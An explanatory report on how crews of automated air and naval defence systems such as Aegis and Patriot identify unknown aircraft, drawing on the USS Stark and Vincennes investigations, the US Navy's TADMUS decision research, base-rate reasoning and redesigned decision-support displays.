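# Information support and human judgement in automated air and naval defence

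## What does the crew of an automated air defence system have to decide?

An air defence system detects and tracks aircraft and missiles, and can shoot them down to protect a ship, a base or a population. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries use such systems. The early ones were guns. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes crews who looked and listened for aircraft, fired on whatever threatened them and coordinated little with the next unit. From the mid-1950s, long-range bombers and the price of guided missiles made this unworkable. Commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker, and they needed radar, data links and computers to arrange it. In the early 1980s, the US Army's land-based missile system, Patriot, put some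 of the decision-making logic into the weapon itself. Aegis is the US Navy's shipborne counterpart.

The decisions the computers leave to the crew are largely matters of judgement. The crew must decide whether the aircraft on the screen is about to attack, and whether to fire before anyone can be certain that it is.

### One contact, from detection to assessment

A US military specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the work of a combat system into four stages: detection and entry, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and pairing threats with weapons, and engagement and its assessment. Suppose a contact, an object that the sensors have detected but nobody has yet identified, appears 40 nautical miles from an Aegis cruiser and flies straight towards it.

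The machine does almost all of the detection and tracking. The Aegis radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time and can hold more than 100 tracks, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A track is the system's running record of one object, with a number, position, course, speed, altitude and assigned identity. People still choose the settings. According to the 1987 investigation that the Department of the Navy (2018) later released, an operator on the frigate USS Stark had to switch the air-search radar to another range mode before the ship picked up an aircraft that others had been reporting for most of an hour.

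People do most of the identification. An operator queries the contact by radio, compares its behaviour with what is known of local traffic and enters a label, which appears beside the track on other displays. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) examined how the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. In it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the cruiser's Aegis combat system as able to recognise an aircraft's type.

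In threat evaluation, the crew judge whether the contact can attack and whether it intends to. Software can rank contacts and recommend a weapon for each, but it has no access to the pilot's intentions. Once someone has authorised fire, the computer works out the intercept and the system guides the missile. Afterwards, the radar shows whether the contact is still flying, and the crew decide whether to shoot again. They can also stop an engagement. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025), an account of how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, quotes investigators who named four orders the officer in charge could have given: negate the engagement, break engage, hold fire or cease fire.

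### Who sits where

On a warship these people work in the combat information center (CIC), the room where the sensor data comes together and the captain or a deputy decides whether to fire. On Vincennes the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat on his behalf, sat before large screens showing the tactical picture. The captain's principal adviser on air defence sat to his left. At other consoles, the anti-air warfare coordinator ran the ship's own air defence team, the tactical information coordinator maintained the tracks, and the identification supervisor sent the radio queries. Other operators watched for radar signals, prepared the missiles or called civil aircraft on the distress frequency.

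The identification supervisor announced over an internal voice circuit what he had seen. The air defence team received his report, the adviser turned it into an assessment, and the captain acted on that. If there was time, the captain also asked the force commander, ashore or afloat, to agree. This arrangement depends on trust, because each listener hears a conclusion and has only seconds to check the reading behind it. Department of Defense investigators found that stations with no assigned place on the main circuit had joined it, and that the traffic made it hard to pass information. They also noted that the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer who wanted it had to read a smaller display at his own console.

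A frigate has fewer people, so some fill two roles. On USS Stark, the officer in charge of the combat information centre watch was also the weapons control officer, and the tactical action officer directed combat whenever the captain was elsewhere.

The crew that makes a Patriot battery's decisions works in a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. A tactical control officer and an assistant sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. At battalion level, a crew in a similar shelter coordinates several batteries and sends them the identities of radar tracks and orders to fire or hold fire. The crew cannot see the sky, so their only information comes from the screens and voice circuits.

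### What the evidence of identity can prove

Some of the evidence comes from watching the contact. Department of Defense investigators gathered the figures below for the Persian Gulf in 1988.

| Evidence | What it supports | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Iranian F-14 fighters reached 500–550 knots when intercepting other aircraft | The same fighters patrolled at 350–400 knots; an Airbus climbs at 350–370 and cruises at 450–460 |
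| Altitude | High, level flight from neutral airspace fits an airliner; a descent towards the ship suggests an attack | An airliner that has just taken off climbs through heights that an attacker also uses |
| Course | A steady bearing and a shrinking range mean that the contact will pass over the ship or close to it | An airway may run over the ship |
| Air corridor | Flight near the centreline fits an airliner | Eighteen air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and military aircraft sometimes followed them |
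| Radar emissions | A recognised radar can reveal the aircraft's type; a lock-on suggests that a launch is near | An attacker can keep its radar off: the Maverick missile needs a view of the target but no radar |
| Flight schedule | An airliner is plausible at that place and hour | Flights leave late, as Iran Air 655 did by 27 minutes, and a timetable does not say which track is which flight |

The remaining evidence depends on an answer from the aircraft or its crew. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. Modes I and II are military, while Mode III serves both military and civil traffic, with codes assigned by controllers. A related civil reply gives altitude, and newer civil sets using Mode S also transmit an address unique to the aircraft. Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted military modes, and a valid reply in either is strong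 evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need the key. A civil reply is much weaker evidence, because military aircraft can send one too. Iranian military aircraft had answered in Modes I, II and III, although the Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had answered in none. A Mode II reply is evidence that an aircraft is not an airliner, since Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with that equipment, but only if the operator has matched the reply to the right aircraft.

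Link 16 is a military data link through which ships, aircraft and ground units share tracks and report their own positions. A position report that matches a radar track is about the best evidence the crew can get that the track is a friend. A missing report is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's terminal may have failed, the aircraft may be out of contact with the network, or the software may have matched its report to another track, and airliners do not carry Link 16.

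A radio challenge gives the ship's position and asks the aircraft to identify itself and state its intentions. Ships in the Gulf transmitted on 243.0 MHz, the military distress frequency, and on 121.5 MHz, the civil one. A reply followed by a turn away is strong evidence that a contact is not hostile. Silence may mean only that the pilot is tuned to another frequency or does not realise that the call is for him, and the investigators thought the wording used in 1988 did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Complying with a ship's request could also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight made the turn that USS Halyburton requested and nearly hit another airliner. A ship cannot test a silent contact by pointing fire-control radar at it, because airliners normally carry no receiver that would warn the pilot.

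Experience of earlier challenges could also mislead a crew. In the month to 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, so a crew had some reason to expect that an aircraft it challenged would be a warplane. Overall, a crew can often show that a contact is friendly, sometimes that it is civil, and rarely that it is hostile until it attacks.

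### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic fire

How much the crew must do to fire depends on the mode they have selected. In manual mode, a person chooses the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes an engagement and waits for approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone intervenes. The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked such arrangements on a ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts if the operator approves, at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts without any input from the operator.

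Patriot has both of the middle settings. According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in automatic mode, which they consider too short to rule out a false target or establish whether the contact is a friend. The same speed is useful against ballistic missiles, and Hawley and colleagues credit the automatic mode with successful interceptions in both Gulf wars. A ship's last-ditch gun has similar settings, and in automatic mode its program selects the threat, fires and assesses the result. On an Aegis ship, the crew can write rules in advance for what the system should do with any track that meets certain conditions. People then make much of the decision before the contact appears, when they write the rule and switch it on.

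Psychologists and engineers call this work supervisory control: a person monitors an automated process, gives it occasional instructions and steps in when necessary. Hawley and colleagues warn that supervisors can lose their skills and their situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defines as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. For the contact at 40 miles, this means noticing that its range is falling on a steady bearing, understanding that it is coming towards the ship, and working out when it could release a weapon. The computer supplies plenty of data, but that does not guarantee that anyone has taken it in. A supervisor may also accept a wrong label because the machine displays it, an error known as automation bias.

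Bode and Watts go further, arguing that automation has left operators with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They advocate new international law on autonomous weapons, and "impossibly" is a strong word given how many contacts crews handle without incident. But they and the Army researchers both describe the job as passive supervision that can turn without notice into an urgent decision.

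### Where five minutes go

The contact approaches the ship at 6 nautical miles a minute, or 360 knots, a speed equally consistent with an airliner or a fighter. The crew first notices it 40 miles from the ship, and it takes five minutes to come within 10 miles.

Suppose the captain wants to intercept the contact no closer than 10 miles away, with a missile that averages 30 miles a minute (a round figure for illustration). The missile takes 20 seconds to fly 10 miles, so he must fire while the contact is still 12 miles out, which is 4 minutes 40 seconds from now. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that 37 seconds separated Stark's two calls to the aircraft that attacked it. Three calls at that interval, with the same wait after the last, take 1 minute 51 seconds. If the first report takes half a minute to get from the console to the captain, and the final assessment and order take another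 half-minute, he has 1 minute 49 seconds left to think.

The calculation understates the time available in one respect, since one operator can call the aircraft while another reports. It also overstates that time, because it assumes the captain has only one contact and nothing else to attend to, and it leaves no time for a second missile if the first one misses. On Vincennes, just over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the captain had less than one minute to decide.

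The 10-mile line is also a choice, and it depends on the attacker's weapons. The Exocet anti-ship missile had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. An aircraft carrying one and first noticed at 40 miles could launch it 20 seconds later.

### The two errors, and USS Stark

A crew can err by firing on a harmless contact or by holding fire on an attacker. Requiring more proof before firing makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Only better evidence, or more time to use it, reduces both.

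The crew of USS Stark made the second error on 17 May 1987, while patrolling international waters in the Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. They correctly identified the approaching aircraft as an Iraqi Mirage, and their captain told the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on it, but the watch wrongly assumed that it would fly past. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and overflew American warships daily, and Washington regarded Iraq as practically an ally. If an American ship had shot down an Iraqi aircraft on suspicion, it would have caused a political crisis.

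At about 21:03, with the Mirage 43 miles away, an operator asked permission to send the standard warning. The tactical action officer told him to wait. Two minutes later, at 32.5 miles, the aircraft turned towards the ship. An operator was tracking it continuously, but nobody in the CIC noticed the turn at the time. The tactical action officer saw it only at about 21:07, the same minute the pilot launched his first Exocet. The ship sent its first challenge at 21:08, as the pilot was launching the second. A lookout then shouted that a missile was inbound. His warning reached the bridge and a telephone talker in the CIC, but Department of the Navy investigators found that it never reached the tactical action officer. Both missiles struck at about 21:09, before Stark had fired a weapon, and killed 37 sailors.

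In the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, is quoted as concluding that the ship's combat system, properly used, could have protected it from even the first hit. His conclusion is more convincing about the minutes before the launch than about the time the missiles were in flight. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, a sister ship's sensors at times lost track of simulated Exocets in trials that same week, and the missiles approached Stark near the edge of the arc its close-in gun could cover.

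Stark's crew could have acted before the launch without shooting anyone down. Three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, that ship's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The same steps would have left Stark's crew ready to fire when the Mirage that attacked them turned towards their ship. The comparison does not prove that these steps would have saved Stark, because the aircraft near Coontz never turned towards that ship.

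After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire. Their superiors stressed that a captain did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the crew of Vincennes made the opposite error. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was not attacking them, and killed all 290 people on board.

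## How do experienced officers judge an unknown aircraft in a few minutes?

The watch on USS Stark expected an approaching attacker to fly past, and the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft. These two incidents prompted the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its psychologists needed to know how experienced officers make such judgements before they could suggest improvements.

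### Matching, recognising and explaining

According to textbook decision theory, the captain should list his options, choose the dimensions that matter, weight them, rate every option on every dimension and take the option with the highest total. Rating three responses on five dimensions means 15 ratings. The captain in the earlier example had 1 minute 49 seconds left to think, so he could spend about seven seconds on each rating, and he would still not know what the contact was when he finished.

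Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) argue in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, a paper from the TADMUS programme, that experienced people rarely work like that. They draw on naturalistic decision research, the study of experts doing their ordinary jobs under pressure in emergency rooms, cockpits, fire services and warships. Researchers in this field have described three strategies that matter in air defence.

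In feature matching, an officer compares what a contact is doing with patterns he remembers. A contact that climbs steadily along an airway and sends a civil IFF reply resembles airliners he has watched before, so he takes it for an airliner.

A recognition-primed decision links the familiar pattern to an action. In the psychologist Gary Klein's model, recognising a situation brings four things to mind together: which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what has worked before. An officer who recognises an airliner expects it to keep climbing along the airway, watches its altitude and lets it pass. In simple cases he acts at once. If he has doubts, he imagines the action to see where it might go wrong, then adjusts it or moves on to the next most typical response, considering one option at a time without ranking them. Hutchins and colleagues treat feature matching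 and recognition-primed decision as two names for one process, but the distinction is useful because an officer can recognise an aircraft correctly and still choose a poor response.

Officers turn to story building when facts are missing or contradict each other. Suppose the presumed airliner leaves the airway, descends and does not answer two radio calls. The officer needs an account of causes and intentions that explains this behaviour. The pilot may be avoiding a storm with his radio on another frequency, or he may be flying a warplane and sending a civil code as a disguise.

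The model comes from Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's research on jurors, who arrange trial evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits it. Pennington and Hastie proposed four principles that govern whether people accept a story and how confident they are in it. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story explains, coherence is how well its parts fit together, uniqueness is whether it is the only story that works as well, and goodness of fit is how closely it matches one of the available choices. In this example, both stories explain the same facts, so the officer should not be very confident in either.

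### What Aegis officers described in interviews

The main evidence that naval officers use these strategies comes from interviews. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about real incidents, using a semi-structured format called the Critical Decision method. They wanted to learn which decisions an anti-air warfare officer makes, how he makes them and which cues he needs. The interviews yielded 14 incidents, in which they identified 183 decisions. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues also published a journal article from this work, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996).

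Of the 183 decisions, 103 were about what was going on. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the analysts classed about 87% of these (roughly 90) as feature matching and the other 13% (roughly 13) as story building.

The remaining 80 were about what to do, and most were not attempts to end the incident:

| Purpose of the action | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Put the ship in a better tactical position | 24 |
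| Manage resources | 22 |
| Settle the incident | 20 |
| Obtain more information | 14 |

Officers arrived at an option by recognising the situation in 95% of the decisions about action. They compared several options in only 5%, or about four decisions. Kaempf and colleagues conclude that officers under time pressure usually "satisfice", meaning that they take the first option that looks good enough. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what the contact is, because an officer who has decided what it is usually knows what to do.

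These counts have limits. The officers described events from memory and may have forgotten alternatives they briefly considered and dropped. Analysts then had to decide which strategy each account illustrated. The 183 decisions also came from only 14 incidents, so a few unusual incidents could shift the percentages. Above all, counting how often officers used each strategy does not show how often it led them to the right answer.

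### Which cues officers weigh most

Later researchers looked more closely at the matching itself. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise a series of interviews, experiments and modelling studies with US Navy personnel who had worked in Aegis CICs and had on average three and a half years of air defence experience at sea. The studies identified 18 cues, but a participant typically used between 6 and 13 of them to assess an aircraft. The researchers gave each cue a weight according to how often participants used it and how early they turned to it. Six stood out, in this order:

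1. the country the aircraft probably came from;
2. its IFF mode;
3. intelligence reports;
4. altitude;
5. closeness to an air lane;
6. the type of radar it was using.

Participants seemed to consider the cues in groups, starting with origin and IFF, then intelligence, altitude and air lane, and then radar emissions. An error in the IFF reading would therefore enter the assessment early.

The list does not rank cues by how well they separate attackers from airliners. An airliner and a fighter from the same country, for example, have the same origin. Speed, course and range are not among the six, although the system updates them continuously. Altitude is informative only at the extremes. Hutchins and colleagues write that officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a potential threat, but many aircraft of both kinds fly between those heights.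 A change in speed can also be ambiguous. A low aircraft may slow down to improve its aim or for some other reason. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with complete data would use about a dozen variables, and that two or three alone do not give a definite answer.

In Liebhaber and Feher's model, the officer begins with a template, a set of expectations for one type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a tactical military aircraft. The template determines which cues he checks, what range of values he expects for each and how threatening he initially takes that type to be. If a reading of 10,000 feet conflicts with the altitude in the template, the aircraft fits the template less well, by an amount that depends on the weight of the cue. The model stops after the six main cues unless one of them is unexpected.

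The officer raises or lowers an aircraft's threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. Participants who examined more cues did not give higher ratings overall, but a single unexpected value among the six main cues often changed a rating.

The researchers turned the model into an algorithm and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.71, so the algorithm accounted for about half of the variation in the participants' ratings. That is respectable agreement, but only with officers' opinions, and an algorithm that copies experienced officers will also copy any mistakes they share.

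### How a first judgement changes the reading of later cues

Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched templates when the data conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36% of the cases where a value was unexpected, participants reconciled it with their template by suggesting another cause for the reading or guessing what the pilot intended. For example, an officer can attribute a low altitude to a recent take-off if he thinks the aircraft is an airliner, or to preparation for an attack if he thinks it is a fighter.

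The template an officer chooses also affects which cues he checks. Participants used different but overlapping sets of cues for supposed airliners and supposed warplanes. A mistaken first guess can therefore lead an officer to skip the cue that would have corrected it. Liebhaber and Feher did not study how officers choose a template, which leaves a large gap because much of the later judgement depends on it.

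Confirmation bias is the general tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. It also appears away from warships. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013), a set of studies of hypothetical risky choices, starts from the established finding that once one option takes the lead, people evaluate new information in a way that favours it.

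An officer is sometimes right to explain away a reading. If a radar track has followed an airway for 20 minutes and one operator then reports an impossible altitude, the operator has probably misread his display. Changing his mind at every odd report would make the officer no safer. An officer goes wrong when he uses his theory to interpret a doubtful report and then counts that report as support for the theory.

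Trained officers can make related errors too. Perrin, Barnett, Walrath and Grossman (2001) tested, in a realistic naval setting, whether judgements change with the order of information or with the way outcomes are described. According to Liebhaber and Feher, order affected the judgements of the US Navy air defence officers, and Adelman and colleagues (1996) had found order effects among US Army officers who operated Patriot. Both results depart from the logical standard, because the same facts should lead to the same conclusion in any order.

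An order effect does not prove confirmation bias, however. Officers who give early reports too much weight may be defending a first impression, but those who give late reports too much weight are abandoning theirs too easily, which is almost the opposite fault and needs a different remedy.

The order in which people receive evidence seems to affect their judgement even when they know the odds. Zhang, Johnson and Wang gave people a realistic tactical task in which they could learn how often each kind of evidence went with each kind of target. The order of the evidence affected their decisions while they were learning, and it still affected their stated beliefs after they had correctly learned most of the frequencies.

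### What a cue is worth when almost every contact is harmless

How much a suspicious cue should change an officer's mind depends on the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are hostile to begin with. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that 5 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, and that a cue appears in 90% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones. The cue looks strong because it is nine times as common among hostile contacts.

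The first cue will appear, on average, in 4.5 of the 5 hostile contacts and 99.5 of the 995 harmless ones. Of the 104 contacts that show it, 4.5 are hostile, or about 4%. Among these 104, a second cue of equal strength will appear in 90% of the hostile contacts and 10% of the harmless ones if it is independent of the first, meaning that among contacts of the same kind, those with the first cue are no more likely to show the second.

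| Evidence | Hostile contacts that fit | Harmless contacts that fit | Chance that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| One cue | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| The same report, repeated | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| Two independent cues | 4.05 | 9.95 | 29% |
| Three independent cues | 3.65 | 1.0 | 79% |

The same result follows from the odds. Before any cue, the odds that a contact is hostile are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Each independent cue multiplies them by nine, because 90% is nine times 10%. One cue raises the odds to 9 to 199, and two raise them to 81 to 199, a probability of 29%.

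A crew that fired on every contact showing both cues would shoot at about 14 aircraft, 10 of them harmless, and would still miss about one of the five attackers. Two cues that seem like strong evidence can therefore fall far short of proof. The captain must also weigh the harm from being hit, so these figures alone don't settle whether to fire on a particular contact.

Hearing the same report again does not make it more likely that the contact is hostile. If three people on a voice circuit pass on one operator's reading, the chance that the contact is hostile is still 4%, but a captain who mistakes their reports for three independent observations will think it is 79%. This is an easy mistake to make in a CIC, where officers hear conclusions and seldom see the readings behind them. A second operator who checks the original display might catch a misreading, but he cannot correct a fault in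 the data both operators see.

Confirmation bias has a similar effect. Suppose an officer already suspects an attack and interprets the next ambiguous cue as hostile 90% of the time, whatever the aircraft is. A hostile reading is then equally likely for an attacker and an airliner, so it should not change his estimate, even though he experiences it as confirmation.

The base rate can change quickly. If fighting breaks out and 50 of every 1,000 contacts are hostile, a contact that shows a single cue has a 32% chance of being hostile, instead of 4%. An intelligence warning can justify treating the same behaviour as more suspicious, but only to the extent that the warning is sound.

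Few people can work out unaided how new evidence should change a probability. In *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), a collection edited by Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, Weber, Binder and Krauss ask why only 24% of people solve such problems even when given the figures as counts, which are easier to work with than percentages. Officers interviewed for the TADMUS programme asked for displays that showed how typical an event was.

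### The case for experts' shortcuts

Naturalistic researchers reject the view that experts are simply bad statisticians. In *Decision Making in Action*, a 1993 volume edited by Klein and colleagues, Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions. In the same book, Marvin Cohen raises six challenges to the prevailing account of decision bias, and asks how researchers identify an error and what harm it does. A judgement that departs from a formula in a laboratory may do no harm in a real job, where information keeps arriving and people can correct themselves.

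Klein also objects to the way psychologists choose their test questions. Collins's *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research* quotes a passage in which he describes mental shortcuts as simple procedures that "usually produce an answer but are not foolproof". One well-known experiment asked whether the letter R is more likely to come first or third in a word. People tend to say first, wrongly, because words that begin with R come to mind more easily. Klein cites Lola Lopes, who argued that such studies had not demonstrated bias in the ordinary sense of the word. A question chosen because a shortcut fails on it cannot show how often the shortcut fails in everyday use.

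There is a serious argument for relying on recognition in air defence. An officer who starts by assuming that a contact is an airliner has in effect allowed for how common airliners are without calculating anything, and he is usually right. Recognition also leaves him time to act, which he would not have if he compared all the options.

But being usually right is a low standard in this work. In the example above, someone who called every contact harmless would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every attack. Officers also learn little about rare cases from experience. Firefighters can see whether a fire goes out, but when an aircraft turns away after a radio challenge, the defending crew seldom learn whether it had been about to attack, so they can repeat a wrong judgement for years without knowing it. There is therefore a much stronger case for trusting expert intuition to recognise routine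 traffic than to spot an attack.

The two positions are compatible in practice. *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making* (Freeman, 1998) describes a method that starts with recognition and adds deliberate checking. Naval officers learned to identify different kinds of uncertainty in their assessments and plans and to handle each kind differently. The researchers tested the training with active-duty officers at two naval facilities, measuring the accuracy of their assessments and the suitability of their actions. Officers in a busy CIC have little time or attention to spare for this checking.

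### What stress and workload do to attention and memory

TADMUS researchers built a laboratory with six stations that simulated Aegis CIC consoles to study how officers perform under pressure. Hutchins and colleagues describe a baseline experiment there with twelve active-duty officers, who worked in pairs as commanding officer and tactical action officer. Other naval personnel played the supporting team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest as well as background traffic.

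With about a dozen variables for each contact, an officer faces between 132 and 168 values over a scenario, many of them changing. He may have to cycle through three or four contacts in a minute. At four a minute, he has 15 seconds for each contact, or little more than a second for each variable, and he also has to talk to people and make decisions in that time. Nobody can hold that much in working memory, the small store of information a person keeps in mind while using it. Attention is limited too. People mostly do one demanding thing at a time, so an officer with several urgent contacts has to switch between them and remember where he left off.

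Stress makes it harder for an officer to build and compare stories, because he must keep at least two explanations in mind along with the evidence for each. Hutchins and colleagues cite well-documented findings that working memory shrinks as stress rises, and they warn of "task fixation", in which one alarming contact absorbs all of an officer's attention. An officer under stress is therefore more likely to stay with the template he already has.

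Hutchins and colleagues report that limited memory and divided attention affected the officers' decisions in baseline testing. The figures above measure the load on the officers, but not how much accuracy they lost to stress. Investigations of real incidents can't measure that loss either, because nobody can rerun the event with a calm crew. Five people in Vincennes's CIC reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Stress is a plausible cause, but so are the displays they were reading and each other's reports.

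The displays of that period made officers rely heavily on memory, even for simple facts. They showed altitude as a number, with no record of earlier values. Suppose an officer reads 14,000 feet for one contact, spends a minute on three others and comes back to find 10,000. The 4,000-foot descent could be the most important fact available to him, but he will notice it only if he remembers the first number.

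## What information do commanders need, and did redesigned displays supply it?

An officer whose display shows only an aircraft's latest altitude has to remember the earlier one to know that it is descending. To find other gaps in the information displays provided, the TADMUS researchers recorded the mistakes naval officers made in a simulator. They then built a decision support system (software that selects, combines or interprets data to help a person decide) and tested whether officers performed better with it.

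### The mistakes officers made in the simulator

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the first sessions, in which ten teams each worked through three scenarios in a simulated Aegis CIC. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where a ship may have 120 to 180 background contacts on its displays at once. Some initially friendly countries had reasons to change sides. Friendly, neutral and hostile states owned many of the same weapons, so a team could not tell whose an aircraft was from its type. In each scenario, at least one unidentified contact came towards the ship, or towards a ship it was protecting, and did not respond to warnings. The aircraft flew away at the end, as most aircraft do in real encounters, so there was no outcome to score and the researchers scored the steps the team took.

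Experts who watched the runs recorded 147 errors. In the largest group, 33 errors, the team lost the tactical picture, although 18 of those came from a single scenario. In 21 cases somebody passed on information and nobody acted on it. Teams were slow to detect or respond to an important contact 15 times. They gave a standard warning late ten times and too early twice. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one they had declared hostile, even when ordering action against the declared hostile.

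These sessions also showed that the supporting teams varied a great deal, and that a late report from one of them could lead an experienced captain into a mistake. For the baseline experiment with twelve officers, the researchers therefore put their own trained personnel in the supporting positions. They counted only "tactically significant" errors, which might cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. An error qualified if the officers lost situation awareness, broke the rules of engagement or failed to defend the ship against a contact close enough to fire.

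Hutchins and colleagues report a mean of 14 such errors, apparently per run, with a range of nine to 22. The officers took about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions. For example, an approaching aircraft came within range to fire its weapon, and the team did not respond.

The errors that involved a loss of situation awareness were more evenly split, with 55% wrong actions and 45% omissions. Wrong warnings made up 29%, and many of those went to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Only two (3%) were decisions to fire, both on Mirage F-1 fighters that may well have been legitimate targets. The researchers counted these as errors because in one case the officers had not established the aircraft's identity, and in the other they had neither warned it nor illuminated it with fire-control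 radar. We can therefore learn about neglect from the experiment, but little about how officers come to fire on a harmless aircraft.

The figure for omitted actions also needs care, because it counts every missing action as an error. An officer who does not warn an aircraft may have forgotten to, or may have decided that a warning would provoke a pilot who posed no threat. Other mistakes are clearer evidence of failing memory and attention. Officers forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft, and reported one as turning away when it was still coming in. They also dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it could still launch a missile. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) also reports that officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, recalled climbing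 aircraft as descending and attributed their own ship's actions to the wrong track.

### From errors to needs

An error is evidence of an information need only if the officer would probably have acted differently with the information in front of him. By that test, the baseline sessions suggest seven needs. The prototype's designers covered them with six modules, each in its own area of the screen.

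| What the officer needed to know | What happened without it | Module |
|---|---|---|
| The contact's current readings | Officers forgot readings or had to ask for them over the voice circuit | Track summary |
| How its behaviour had changed | They recalled climbing aircraft as descending | Track history |
| Evidence against the current identification | They kept their first assessment whatever arrived later | Basis for assessment |
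| Which facts were missing | They filled gaps with old intelligence or with what similar contacts had done | Basis for assessment |
| What is normal for each type of contact | They had to recall typical values from training and experience | Comparison to normal values |
| Which actions were due | They took about half of the required actions | Response manager |
| Which contacts needed attention | They neglected important ones | Track priority list and alerts |

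The ship's systems already held most of this information. Morrison and colleagues set out to present existing data in a more useful form, and largely to replace numbers with graphics. This was a sensible way to address forgotten altitudes and overdue warnings, but it could not supply facts that no sensor had collected, such as the pilot's intentions.

### How the six modules worked

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe a screen whose top half helped the captain and the tactical action officer decide quickly whether to fire on one contact. The bottom half analysed that contact more closely and listed the others that needed attention.

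The track summary showed the selected contact's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, labelled and aligned so that an officer could find each value quickly. It also showed the software's assessment of whether the contact was a threat.

The track history showed the contact's path on a graph, along with the areas that its weapons and the ship's weapons could reach. An officer who turned his attention back to a descending aircraft would see a line sloping downwards. He could also see whether the aircraft was close enough to fire, without having to remember its missile's range.

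The response manager showed the ship's planned actions as bars along a scale of distance. Each bar ran from the earliest to the latest point at which an action would be effective. A moving pointer marked the contact's position, and colours distinguished completed actions from outstanding ones. Suppose the ship's orders call for a first warning when a contact is between 40 and 30 miles away. A contact approaching at 6 miles a minute crosses that range in 100 seconds. An officer dealing with three other aircraft can easily miss that interval, and the pointer shows how much of it is left.

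The basis for assessment module, which was meant to support story building, listed the evidence for the current identification, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer had to accept. If he judged an aircraft to be a threat, one assumption might be that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down could prompt him to send a friendly aircraft to look. Some earlier evidence supported this kind of display. According to Hutchins and colleagues, Tolcott and Marvin had found in 1988 that Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when a display made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit.

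The module was limited because its designers assumed a fixed set of possible conclusions and assigned each item of data to one of them. It could present the evidence clearly but could not check its accuracy. If an operator attached another aircraft's IFF reply to the track, the module would list that reply alongside the correct readings.

The comparison to normal values used coloured chips to show whether each of eight readings fitted a typical threat, fitted a typical non-threat or was unknown. The officer could move the cursor over a chip to see details that he would otherwise have requested from the electronic warfare operator. For a Cyrano IV radar, for instance, the display showed that the F-1 aircraft carries it and that the threat was the Exocet missile.

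The chips partly met the officers' earlier request for displays showing how typical an event was, but they did not account for how rare attackers are.

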